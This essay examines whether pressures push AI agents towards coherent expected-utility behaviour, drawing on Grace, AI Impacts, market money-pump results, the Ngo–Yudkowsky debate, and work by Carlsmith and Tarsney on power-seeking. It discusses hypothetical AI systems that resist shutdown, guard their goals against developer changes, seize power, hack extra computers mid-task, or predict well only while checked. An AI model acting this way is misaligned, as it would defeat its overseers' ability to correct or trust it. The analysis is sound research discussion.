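Grace defends a weaker claim, that something pushes agents towards coherence even if they never become fully coherent. Grace accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but replies that behaviour can be unlikely for a coherent agent even when it is possible.

Suppose an AI assistant offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evening-only access, when the ordinary membership cost $5. If the assistant prefers better memberships and lower prices, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. An observer could still invent a utility function that fits these choices,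 such as one that rewards agreeing to things.

Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to resemble its earlier self, with less internal conflict. If it was indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It should also get more done, since it no longer undoes its own work. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans wastes a lot of effort, and would achieve more under any one of them. Grace therefore thinks that becoming more coherent will usually make agents better at pursuing their goals, and will rarely turn them into something like Shah's twitching robot.

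Agents may become coherent because they reform themselves, because their makers or a selection process favour coherence, or because coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones. Grace doesn't know how strong these pressures are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the choices Allais described. But this may be a poor guide to AI systems, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long, and because agents differ in how easily they can change themselves.

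Grace's follow-up, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It can alter its own preferences.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. A trader can sell it an apple for $2 and buy the apple back for $1. We would say the agent has lost a dollar, but it considered both trades fair, so it could just as well conclude that $1 is worth as much as $2 and that nothing has gone wrong. People rarely reason like this, and they seem to become more consistent with time. Anyone who expects the same of an unfamiliar AI system needs a reason to think it will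 treat the lost dollar as a problem.

Greater capability helps with the first condition, and probably with the last, because a more capable agent is better at examining itself and perhaps at changing itself. It has no obvious effect on the third. It could help or hurt with the second, since a more capable agent may have more to lose but may also be harder to exploit. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

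### What do makers and training reward?

An agent's makers can remove inconsistencies that the agent can't detect, but they may not be aiming for coherence. Suppose you refuse to buy a red ball for $13, and your AI assistant then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The assistant may be coherent, with one price for Tuesdays and another for the rest of the week. You would still want to change it, because its preferences differ from yours. Makers push an agent to agree with them, which makes it coherent only to the extent that they are.

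A selection process can favour coherent behaviour without any understanding of preferences. *Agency and Coherence*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical population of creatures that copy themselves and have random reflexes. Some turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, so they end up where they started. Others happen never to undo their own work. If the resulting changes help them reproduce, creatures like them will become more common.

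This depends on coherence requiring few resources. A commenter under the post compared a coherent agent with one that takes 1% less time per step but acts incoherently on 1% of steps. If one incoherent step is enough to lose, the faster agent is still more likely than not to win a race of up to 68 steps, because its chance of making no incoherent step in 68 is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5%. At 69 steps, that chance falls just below half. Selection on short tasks could therefore favour the less coherent agent, and natural selection can favour inconsistent choices for other reasons too.

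*Agency and Coherence* also distinguishes training an agent alone from training it among rivals. An agent that learns alone is penalised for its inconsistencies only when it happens to meet a situation that exposes them. Coherent rivals would seek out such situations. Enough solitary training might eventually have the same effect, but only for the kinds of situation it includes.

A system that learns several jobs could score well on each and still be wasteful overall. Suppose its developers reward it for buying office supplies cheaply and, separately, for making deliveries quickly. It might spend an extra hour to save $5 on supplies, and pay $50 to save an hour on a delivery. Together these choices waste $45 without saving any time, but neither score would reflect the loss. If the system never compares the two jobs itself, nothing in the training pushes it to value an hour the same in both.

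Success and coherence can also conflict. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig compare two people's beliefs about whether HIV causes AIDS. One is 99% sure that it doesn't and gives a 1% chance that it does, which is coherent but disastrously wrong. The other is 99.9% sure that it does and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't, which is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 100.9%. The second person would still give patients the right drugs, so training that rewarded good results would favour that person over the first.

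Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, surveyed economists at the American Economic Association's 2006 meeting about a screening test for prostate cancer. Those whose probabilities violated Bayes' rule, which specifies how different conditional probabilities must fit together, tended to be more accurate than average, while the consistent ones were substantially less accurate. The researchers also looked for evidence that inconsistent beliefs caused economic losses and found none. This suggests that some inconsistencies do too little harm for optimisation to remove them, though one survey about one medical test doesn't show that inconsistency helps anyone.

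Yudkowsky could reply that it is easy to make two probabilities add up to 100%, so a sufficiently optimised agent would be both accurate and consistent. This is probably right for agents near the limit of optimisation. But an agent could become influential well before that point, while training was still correcting its larger mistakes.

### Who profits from an inconsistency?

People seem to learn quickly from being exploited. A person may choose lottery A over lottery B and yet ask only $3 to sell A but $5 to sell B, which psychologists call a preference reversal. An experimenter can sell this person B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, making $2. Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, but only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything.

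In four experiments, researchers exploited participants' preference reversals, and the reversals became either rarer or less costly. In one group that Chu and Chu studied, reversals dropped from 55 to 1 after three exploitative trades. Cherry and colleagues saw the rate fall from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In the experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, reversals didn't become rarer, but their average cost fell by 39%. When nobody exploited the participants, reversals declined in several experiments, but Loomes and colleagues found no decline over six rounds with real money.

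These participants may have learned only to avoid one kind of losing trade, without becoming more consistent generally. People may also rarely get such lessons outside a laboratory. Arkes and colleagues also searched 107 articles for a case of someone being continually exploited through circular preferences, and found none. Perhaps people are hard to exploit in this way, or hardly anyone has tried. Either way, people seem to face little pressure to fix their circular preferences.

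In a competitive market, an attempt to run a money pump may fail. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that, in competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. This holds for a wide range of inconsistent preferences, whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with a consumer who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats on the three days, then on day one she wants to maximise

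ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

and on day two she wants to maximise

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

The logarithms mean that each extra unit is worth less to her than the one before. On day one, she gives days two and three equal weight, but on day two, she gives day two twice the weight of day three. Her preferences are coherent on each day, but they change between days and she doesn't expect them to.

Suppose she can deal with only one trader. On day one, the trader offers to swap her 3, 2 and 1 units for 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46. She finds this just as good, because it evens out the last two days, and she accepts. On day two she wants to eat sooner, so the trader offers 1.84 units that day and 0.92 the next, and she accepts again. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units, less on every day than she started with, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit.

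If several traders compete for her business, they have to offer her better prices. On day one she swaps 3, 2 and 1 for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and on day two she swaps back. She has lost nothing, although her preferences are as inconsistent as before. She would also have been safe from the single trader if she had foreseen her change of mind. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the same work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) considered markets where trading costs something. Money pumps are plausible there, but only for people who mispredict their own future behaviour.

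Her inconsistency can still hurt her in a competitive market. Laibson shows that if she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for the three days, she will trade her way to 3, 2 and 1. On each day she considers this worse than her starting allocation, even on day one, when she gets more to eat. She therefore has a reason to change, although nobody has run a money pump on her. She still eats 6 units in total, so no trader has taken any food from her.

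Where firms do profit from a mistake, competition may not correct it. Laibson describes a market in which some bank customers don't foresee certain fees. Suppose an account costs $100 to provide and half the customers end up paying $60 in unexpected fees. Competition then pushes the price of opening an account down to $70. A rival bank could charge $100 with no fees and warn everyone about the other banks' fees. But customers who heeded the warning would do better to keep the $70 account and avoid the fees, if avoiding them took less than $30 worth of effort, so the rival would gain nothing by warning them. These customers are uninformed rather than incoherent, but firms could have just as little reason to correct an inconsistency.

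An AI system that trades in a competitive market could therefore remain inconsistent for a long time without falling behind its competitors. It would face more pressure to become consistent if it depended on one trader who understood its preferences better than it did.

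## Would the weakest agent able to change the world already be a consequentialist?

An inconsistent agent may survive for years if nobody exploits it, but surviving is much easier than changing the world. Perhaps changing the world is so hard that only a consequentialist could do it, meaning an agent that chooses its actions by their predicted outcomes, whether or not it accepts the ethical theory of that name. If so, Omohundro's predictions about resisting shutdown and acquiring resources might hold for even the weakest agent able to change the world, despite many smaller inconsistencies.

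Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in writing in September 2021, with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moderating. Yudkowsky thought that the first AI systems able to change the world's course would be consequentialists unless people worked hard to make them something else. Ngo thought that very useful systems of a safer kind might come first. Yudkowsky asked readers not to treat any one reply as his main argument, because he had tailored his replies to Ngo's questions. In them he argued against Ngo's doubts and left out much of why he himself fears AI.

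### Powerful enough for what?

"Powerful AI" could mean a program that beats everyone at chess or one that runs the planet. Yudkowsky specified how powerful he meant by naming a task the AI must be able to do. He expected developers to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as broadly able as a human, and learn to scale it up to dangerous levels. At best, only a few groups would have it for the next three months to two years, and then somebody would scale it up far enough to destroy the world. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AGI to prevent this. He called an act large enough to do so a pivotal act.

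His usual example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He used it to show roughly how much power the job takes, not as a proposal. He had a more manageable act in mind, which he didn't name.

The example sets a minimum level of capability. If people could perform a pivotal act without advanced AI, they could do it today, and Yudkowsky knew of no such act. Anyone who suggests using a weaker, safer system therefore has to explain what it would do. He used a rock as an example of something that is very safe but can't save the world.

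Ngo complained that this framing assumes doom by default, and he suggested easier acts. AI might monitor AGI projects well enough for the US and China to cooperate without suspecting each other of racing in secret. Or it might scare world leaders into slowing down by producing evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky thought that governments would never accept enough monitoring, and that a system able to persuade leaders so reliably would be a superhuman manipulator, about the worst kind of system to try to make safe. He thought the job required a system noticeably better than humans at designing nanomachines.

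The harder the required act, the more plausible it is that only a consequentialist could perform it. Someone who thinks monitoring would be enough can accept everything Yudkowsky says about nanomachines and still expect a weaker kind of system to suffice.

### From hard problems to consequentialism

Designing a nanomachine involves solving many smaller problems. Yudkowsky argued that a training process would more easily find patterns that fit together and help with all of them than a separate trick for each one, though separate tricks are possible in principle. He cited humans as evidence, because natural selection rewarded our ancestors for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the brains that were good at this turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants too, which selection had never rewarded.

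Yudkowsky said these patterns all involve search. The agent considers an action, works out what it would lead to, scores the result and looks for an action that scores higher. Much of science works like this, because someone has to search for an experiment whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove smaller theorems on the way to a larger one. Yudkowsky thought designing nanomachines and taking over the world were like driving red cars and driving blue cars. It would be very hard to train a system to do one well but be unable to do the other, because the two tasks share too much.

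Yudkowsky's claim is about what developers will get by default. He repeatedly corrected Ngo for making him sound as if he thought other kinds of mind were impossible. He said that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but he didn't expect anyone to know how in time.

Ngo asked whether animals do this kind of searching. Yudkowsky replied that a whole cat is a "baby consequentialist" because, wherever the mouse starts, the cat finds movements that end with the mouse caught. The cat's visual cortex may do little or no searching, but it is only one part of the animal.

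A cat may hunt mice without searching through possible plans. When it misses a mouse, its brain changes slightly in many places, and it acts on the changed habits next time. These habits all help it catch mice because earlier failures shaped them. Someone who checked the cat's neurons one by one for a plan might never find one. Humans learn this way too, but they also search through imagined plans, which Yudkowsky thought was part of why humans have spaceships and cats don't.

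The cat example also shows how weak a sense the word "consequentialist" can have. A cat can be very good at catching mice but hopeless with doors, and it poses no risk of taking over the world. If the threshold agent were a consequentialist only in this sense, few interesting predictions would follow. Yudkowsky needs it to search across many kinds of problems, as humans do.

Ngo also suggested that a mind might follow rules, or aim at obedience, just as naturally as it pursues outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why, if so, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. A courier asked to deliver a parcel can go round a closed road, wait for a flood to recede or borrow a bicycle. A rulebook that worked as well would need a rule for every road, flood and missing van. The goal is simple, but the behaviour that achieves it is complicated because the world is complicated. Yudkowsky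 said that people write rulebooks anyway because they don't trust officials to pursue the goal honestly. Jaan Tallinn thought people are right to want rule-following from agents they have to trust, even though it makes those agents less competent. Ngo agreed that complexity makes consequentialism valuable, and said his original claim had been far too general.

Yudkowsky's last step is the most contentious. Ngo imagined a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and writes a plan for someone else to carry out. He thought it could reason about consequences without being a consequentialist, since it wouldn't be choosing its words to achieve anything. Yudkowsky answered that the plan itself is consequentialist, because it would steer events towards an outcome even if a mindless time machine had printed it. He accepted that Ngo's system might be somewhat safer, but said that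 someone could make it dangerous without changing anything inside it, by giving it the real world as its situation.

Soares tried to make this more concrete with the example of a start-up plan that almost always makes its founder rich. Such a plan must include ways to spot competitors, respond to them and recover from setbacks. It also can't keep undoing its own work, as the traveller with the three taxis did. Soares likened a good plan to a laser, in which all the light moves in step, a comparison he borrowed from Yudkowsky.

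This seems right about plans, but it leaves open what the planner is like. A travel agent can write an excellent plan for a holiday she has no wish to take. Similarly, a system could write the start-up plan without caring whether anyone follows it, and would then have no reason to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro's predictions are about what the agent itself will do, so they apply only to a planner that uses its plans for its own ends.

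Shah raised a similar point that November in his debate with Yudkowsky, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. He first understood Yudkowsky to mean that any workable plan for building nanomachines is dangerous, whatever its source, which seemed obviously false if the source had good motives. He later decided that Yudkowsky meant something narrower, that reading a plan before following it gives little protection because a superintelligence with bad aims would choose one that looked fine. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it assumes the system has aims, which Ngo was questioning.

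### Could understanding come without agency?

Ngo thought AI systems might become much better than humans at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to act on it. He pointed to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which could do various reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised huge numbers of shallow patterns, and suspected simply making such models bigger wouldn't produce a true AGI.

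Ngo also thought that humans are a misleading guide to AI. Our ancestors had to spend their days surviving, whereas developers can train an AI system mostly to answer questions. Each human also has to relearn what their parents knew, because genes can hold so little of it, and this favoured people who were good at new tasks. Yudkowsky agreed with both points. Ngo concluded that an AI system as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but warned that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can improve one without getting the other.

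Ngo answered that ignorance can also bias people the other way, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind must both see and hear. So neither could settle the matter by pointing to the other's ignorance, and neither had a detailed account of the mechanisms.

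Ngo's most concrete proposal was an agent that can reason in powerful and general ways but can't carry out a scheme that takes a year. Developers train it to run scientific experiments that last a few hours or days, and it becomes very good at understanding the data. If they leave it running for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing, because nobody trained it to have a long-term memory.

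Yudkowsky had considered similar limits and thought they might help, but not enough to make the system safe. He mentioned Transformer-XL, an earlier language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and, as he remembered it, could then handle about 4,000. Given that tenfold increase, he wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold one. If the same happened with how long an agent can stay on task, training on eight-hour experiments could produce an agent that keeps going for 800 hours, or about a month. Researchers have since begun to measure how long AI agents stick to a goal, so we no longer have to rely on this analogy.

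The underlying disagreement was about whether agency comes in degrees. Ngo thought an agent could have a small amount of the ability to reason about affecting the world, and that doing good science requires much less of it than being a chief executive. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the machinery that produces it. He argued by analogy that people in the sixteenth century would have found it almost as hard to make one mRNA vaccine as to make a hundred million.

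That argument works well for vaccines, where nearly all the difficulty is in making the first one, but it is less convincing for planning. Someone who can organise a dinner party has some of the abilities needed to organise an invasion, but we wouldn't expect them to do it well.

Ngo also pointed out that the systems that matter most are the first ones above human level, and that humans are messy. Their goals, styles of reasoning and willingness to conform vary greatly between cultures. He saw no reason why early AGIs couldn't be equally messy, in ways their training encouraged. Yudkowsky thought the messiness already begins to lessen at the top of the human range. His example was von Neumann, who had opinions about politics and helped develop the theory of utility as well as doing mathematics. But one very clever man's work on utility functions is weak evidence that very clever agents have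 them, and plenty of great scientists have had chaotic lives.

In their next conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed self-improving AI, a powerful idea that had proved less relevant than expected. Yudkowsky used to write a lot about it, but AI then became much more capable without improving itself. Ngo suspected that consequentialism might turn out the same way. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments about self-improvement hadn't been wrong, but that something else had happened first. This is a fair defence of the idea, but it rather helps Ngo, because the question about the weakest agent that could change the world is about what happens first.

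### The half-capable window

As Soares understood the disagreement, Yudkowsky was fairly confident that there is no "half-capable" window between systems that memorise shallow patterns and frightening, laser-like consequentialists, or at least that humanity wouldn't pass through it slowly. Soares understood Ngo to place much of his hope in that window, because people could learn how to align AI in practice at its beginning and might be able to save the world somewhere in the middle, without using such consequentialists.

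Yudkowsky didn't rule the window out, and said he would have no right to complain if it happened, but he mostly didn't expect it. In a note added that November, he said he would be very pleasantly surprised if humanity spent five years with AI systems that could dramatically increase world output and that people were actually using to do so. He knew of no single principle that forbade it, but several ordinary things would have to go differently from how he expected.

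He also thought that no AI system would, before the world ended, build the tiny machines or organisms needed to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level and put them on a plate. He thought this was roughly as hard as inventing a branch of engineering in an area where nobody can run detailed simulations that take little compute. People might eventually do it without a laser-like system, but he expected such a system to come first.

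Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. Suppose aliens promised to save the world in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that developers could produce one with a shallow mind. It would memorise vast numbers of patterns in proofs by practising against itself, and an outer program would direct a very deep search through possible steps. The mind might never understand mathematics as deeply as humans do, or think about itself at all. If a pivotal act required only proving a theorem, he would immediately make this approach his main line of research. But he denied that solving the alignment problem was anything like proving a theorem.

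The exception makes his position more reasonable but harder to test. He accepts that superhuman performance at a difficult intellectual task may not require a general consequentialist, yet he claims that every task that would save the world happens to require one.

Shah accepted more of this than Ngo did. He agreed that plans with very large effects require consequentialist reasoning, and that people will eventually build AI systems that produce such plans. But he expected the shallow patterns in AI systems to deepen gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. He also doubted that AGI must be so coherent that it would refuse correction, and thought its planning might end up aimed at a good enough goal without much special effort.

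Yudkowsky described one way a weak, disorganised system could become coherent. A model that learns to predict text might start with dozens of separate aims that together produce good predictions. As developers made it larger, these aims might merge into a single set of values, which the model could satisfy best by transforming the universe. It would then keep predicting well for as long as it expected someone to check its predictions. This seems possible, but the smaller model already does useful work before its aims merge. There is therefore still a half-capable period, and how much people could achieve in it depends on how long it lasts.

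Ngo said afterwards that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. He still didn't think Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence were compelling enough to support his conclusions. The two had also argued about whether expected-utility theory has made any successful predictions, and didn't resolve that either.

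### What has happened since 2021?

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that computing the permanent of a grid of numbers using only addition and multiplication takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The permanent is much like the determinant but without the minus signs. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this result since the late 1970s. Both companies also published versions that the proof checker Lean can verify.

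Ngo had expected AI to become far better than humans at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the outside world. The proofs fit the first half of that prediction but aren't evidence about the second, since a system could write the same proof with or without such goals. They also fit Yudkowsky's exception for mathematics, but they don't show that he was right about how it would work. He had been imagining a narrow program with shallow patterns and a deep search, and both companies build general-purpose models.

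The proofs do count against a scenario he described to Shah, in which people experimented with descendants of GPT-4 but never got them to design interesting new things by reasoning in writing. He also expected that plain language models trained on huge amounts of text wouldn't learn to reason like a smart human engineer before the world ended. A proof of a famous open problem is interesting and new. He could reply that mathematics isn't engineering, and he had allowed that even small changes in a model's design might make a difference. But he seems to have underestimated how much language models could do by reasoning in writing.

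Yudkowsky's prediction about self-driving cars was more clearly wrong, even after he softened it. In September 2021, he told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. That November he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would very tentatively guess". By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to the *Fortune* article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

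But Yudkowsky thought that companies with near-AGI technology could probably build a self-driving car, and that regulators wouldn't let them sell it in time. He had also described scenarios in which more limited AI learned to drive well before AGI arrived. So he hadn't based his prediction on the idea that driving requires a mind able to end the world. The taxis are evidence against his view of timing and regulation, but very little evidence about consequentialism.

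The same is true of his guess that humanity would have roughly human-level AGI for less than five years before having AGI that could destroy the world if somebody turned it up. Five years have passed since he said this, but he was counting from the arrival of human-level AGI, and people disagree about whether it has arrived.

These events make a half-capable window look more likely than Yudkowsky thought. AI systems have solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and others drive passengers through cities, but none has destroyed the world. Ngo also hoped that people could use the systems in this window to end the danger, but so far these systems have not stopped anyone from building more dangerous ones.

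### A proof, an economic shock or a seizure of power

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word, consequentialist, for cats, plans and world-conquering machines. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses more specific criteria. He is concerned with AI systems that have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.
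- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

For example, a strategically aware system would be about as good as a human at predicting what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

A planner in this sense doesn't have to maximise expected utility, have simple or constant objectives, or plan all the time. It could even consist of many parts that don't plan. But Carlsmith excludes thermostats and randomly twitching robots. He also excludes a system that only writes plans, unless it writes them to promote its own objectives. This last exclusion puts him closer to Ngo than to Yudkowsky.

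A system can plan without having strategic awareness. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the board. As Carlsmith understood it, some self-driving cars also plan, but the maps and short-term traffic predictions they use are much too limited for strategic awareness. *Fortune* reported that one Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The car was presumably just looking for a way past an obstacle, though we might suspect a person who did the same of defiance.

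With these criteria, we can ask what the weakest system able to produce a given effect would need.

To prove a theorem, an AI system needs to search for steps that lead to it. The system doesn't need any information about people, let alone about what it could gain from controlling them. Its proof could still have a very large effect. If the proof revealed a fast way to break common encryption, criminals could use it to do enormous damage, but the criminals would plan the thefts, not the system.

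An economic shock probably doesn't require strategic awareness either. Carlsmith notes that many valuable tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness at current levels of performance, and he expects systems without them to have large effects on the world. A million copies of a good driving program could put many drivers out of work without modelling the labour market. Even Yudkowsky could imagine text models reducing a country's output by 5% by automatically filing lawsuits and environmental objections. But Carlsmith also expects some pressure to build systems with planning and strategic awareness, because these abilities are useful for many jobs and training a system that has them may be the easiest way to get the work done. So a shock may come from a more capable system than the weakest one that could cause it.

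Taking power is different because people resist. They change the locks, cut the electricity and warn each other, so a fixed list of tricks soon stops working. A system that took power by itself and kept it would have to notice these responses and plan around them. It would also need to understand what power is good for, or it would have no reason to keep it. Yudkowsky's argument seems strong here, and the weakest system that could take and keep power by itself would very likely be a consequentialist in his sense and a strategically aware planner in Carlsmith's.

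But an AI system doesn't have to act by itself. A general who wants to overthrow a government might use one system to break into communications and another to write propaganda, and do all the planning himself. Soares would say that the general and his machines together still carry out a consequentialist plan, and this seems right. We should expect the general to resist anyone who tries to stop him, but we have no reason to expect the program that writes his propaganda to do so.

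Taking power is more demanding than causing a disaster. A computer virus can spread around the world and do terrible harm without a plan or any idea of what power is. If the effect we care about is a collapsed power grid, the weakest agent that could cause it may be much simpler than one that could take over the country afterwards.

The weakest agent able to change the world is probably a consequentialist if changing the world means seizing power without human help, but probably isn't if producing a proof or causing an economic shock counts. Even an agent that seizes power needs to plan well only about getting and keeping it.

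## How coherent must an agent be for a given prediction to hold?

An agent could plan well about getting power and still have inconsistent preferences about everything else. To decide whether an expected-utility prediction will hold for it, we have to ask whether it is sufficiently capable and relevantly coherent. An agent is sufficiently capable if it could produce the effect we care about, and Yudkowsky's pivotal act is one way to specify that effect. It is relevantly coherent if its preferences are consistent over the outcomes, stakes and time span that the prediction concerns.

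Suppose the effect is bankrupting a large company, and the prediction is that the agent will act this month to keep its position next year.

| | Relevantly coherent | Not relevantly coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently capable | A finance director determined to keep her job | A board whose majority changes every month and reverses the last month's decisions |
| Not sufficiently capable | A junior clerk determined to keep his job | A temp who resolves to stay every Monday and to leave every Friday |

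Coherence and capability don't imply each other. The clerk wants to stay as steadily as the finance director does, but he can't sign for anything bigger than a box of paper. The board can borrow and spend billions because the law gives it that authority, whether or not its decisions fit together, and it might even ruin the company by reversing itself so often.

An agent's ability to produce an effect is harder to separate from its consistency when the effect takes a long time. A board can approve a disastrous takeover in an afternoon. But if bankrupting the company took five years of steady work, a board that changed its mind every month probably couldn't do it. If a board could do it, that would be evidence that the board is somewhat consistent, but not that it would fight to keep its seats.

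### A millionaire with circular tastes

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with mushroom, they pay a penny for pineapple and then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, so each cycle costs them one cent.

Suppose this person has $1 million and prefers more money to less whenever the pizza stays the same. If someone put them through the cycle once a minute for a year, they would lose 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600 cents, or $5,256, which is about half a percent of their fortune.

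Many predictions about this person still hold. They will pick up a $20 note from the pavement, sell their house to the highest bidder and refuse to pay $500 for a slice of pizza. But we can't use a ranking of toppings to predict which slice they will end up with, and they will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the slice they started with.

The person's preferences over combinations of pizza and money are circular too. They would rather have a mushroom slice and a penny than the slice alone, yet a series of swaps they like takes them from the first to the second. The forecast about the $20 note still works because picking it up doesn't change which slice they have.

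The amount the person would pay also matters. If they would pay $10,000 for the swap to pineapple, a hundred cycles would use up the whole million. Any forecast that they will still be rich next year would then depend on whether a seller takes them through those cycles.

Agents might resolve their serious inconsistencies and leave minor ones in place. A commenter under *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a 2023 forum post, suggested that agents tend to resolve inconsistencies in what they currently care about very much. The commenter didn't expect agents to become utility maximisers in everything, because this would require changing themselves in ways that their existing preferences oppose.

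### What does each prediction require?

Different predictions need different amounts of coherence:

| Prediction | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| It takes a free resource | A wish for more of the resource, or of something it provides, and enough foresight to see its use |
| It weighs risks consistently | All four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, over the gambles in question |
| It protects its goals from change | Preferences that are stable over time and extend beyond the current task |
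| It seeks lasting power over people | Plans that control its behaviour, enough steadiness to carry them out, concern for outcomes far enough ahead, and a judgement that power is worth the cost and risk |

The first requirement is easy to meet. A traveller with circular preferences over three cities will still take a free rail pass that covers all of them, as long as he foresees wanting to travel.

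Weighing risks is much more demanding. Suppose someone finds $400 for certain as good as a 50% chance of $1,000. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and of $1,000 at 1, then $400 has a utility of 0.5. We can predict that they will find a 20% chance of $400 as good as a 10% chance of $1,000, because both have an expected utility of 0.1.

This prediction depends on every axiom. Without Completeness or Continuity, there might be no odds at which the person is indifferent, and then we would have no number to start from. Without Transitivity, we might get a different number by comparing the $400 with something else. Without Independence, the number might not carry over to smaller chances, and someone who chooses as Allais described would probably prefer the 10% chance of $1,000.

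An agent protects its goals only if it cares about something that a change of goals would affect. An agent that wants the company to grow for the next five years has reason to mind if its developers change its goals tonight, but one that wants only to finish today's spreadsheet does not. The agent's preferences also have to last, or it may defend a goal one day and help someone remove it the next.

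The last row of the table comes from a 2025 essay in which Carlsmith sets out what an AI system would need before it sought power in the way people worry about. It must be able to plan, and its plans must drive what it does. It must also consider seizing power as an option and have enough time to use the power it gains. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it might not have time. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith's earlier version, illustrates a lack of steadiness with a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.

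Even an agent that meets all these conditions may decide that power isn't worth it. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of success. If she succeeds, she will have to leave the country and live under another name. To predict her choice, we need to know how much she likes her present life, wants the money, objects to lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

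Suppose she gives her present life a utility of 60, escaping with the money 100 and getting caught 0, with her moral objections already included. Stealing then has an expected utility of 50, so we predict that she stays honest. But the two values are close, so if she liked her job slightly less or weighed risks in an unusual way, our prediction could easily be wrong. If success were almost certain, we would mainly need to know whether she preferred the money to her job.

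Carlsmith makes a similar point about an AI system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would have little reason to worry about failure, and it could probably take over without doing anything it disliked. A very capable agent can therefore be easier to predict than a weak one, even if it is no more coherent, because it faces fewer close decisions.

### Can we rank options by how much power they give?

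Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined what we can predict about an agent that maximises expected utility when we know almost nothing about its goals. He also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change. In other words, he grants the coherence that other people argue about, and then works out how much it tells us. (He is sceptical that optimisation really produces agents like this.)

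Tarsney compares situations by the lotteries an agent could bring about from each. A situation gives more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he supposes that its utility function is drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and rules out no range of utilities, but the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

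On the simplest of Tarsney's four definitions, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose a traveller can take a voucher for Cardiff or Bangkok, or one for Cardiff, Bangkok or Amsterdam. If all we know is that she likes one city best, there is a one-in-three chance that it is Amsterdam, in which case she takes the second voucher. Otherwise the two vouchers are equally good and she picks at random. She takes the second voucher with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Tarsney proves that, whatever the details of the draw, an agent is more likely than not to choose the situation that gives more power in this sense.

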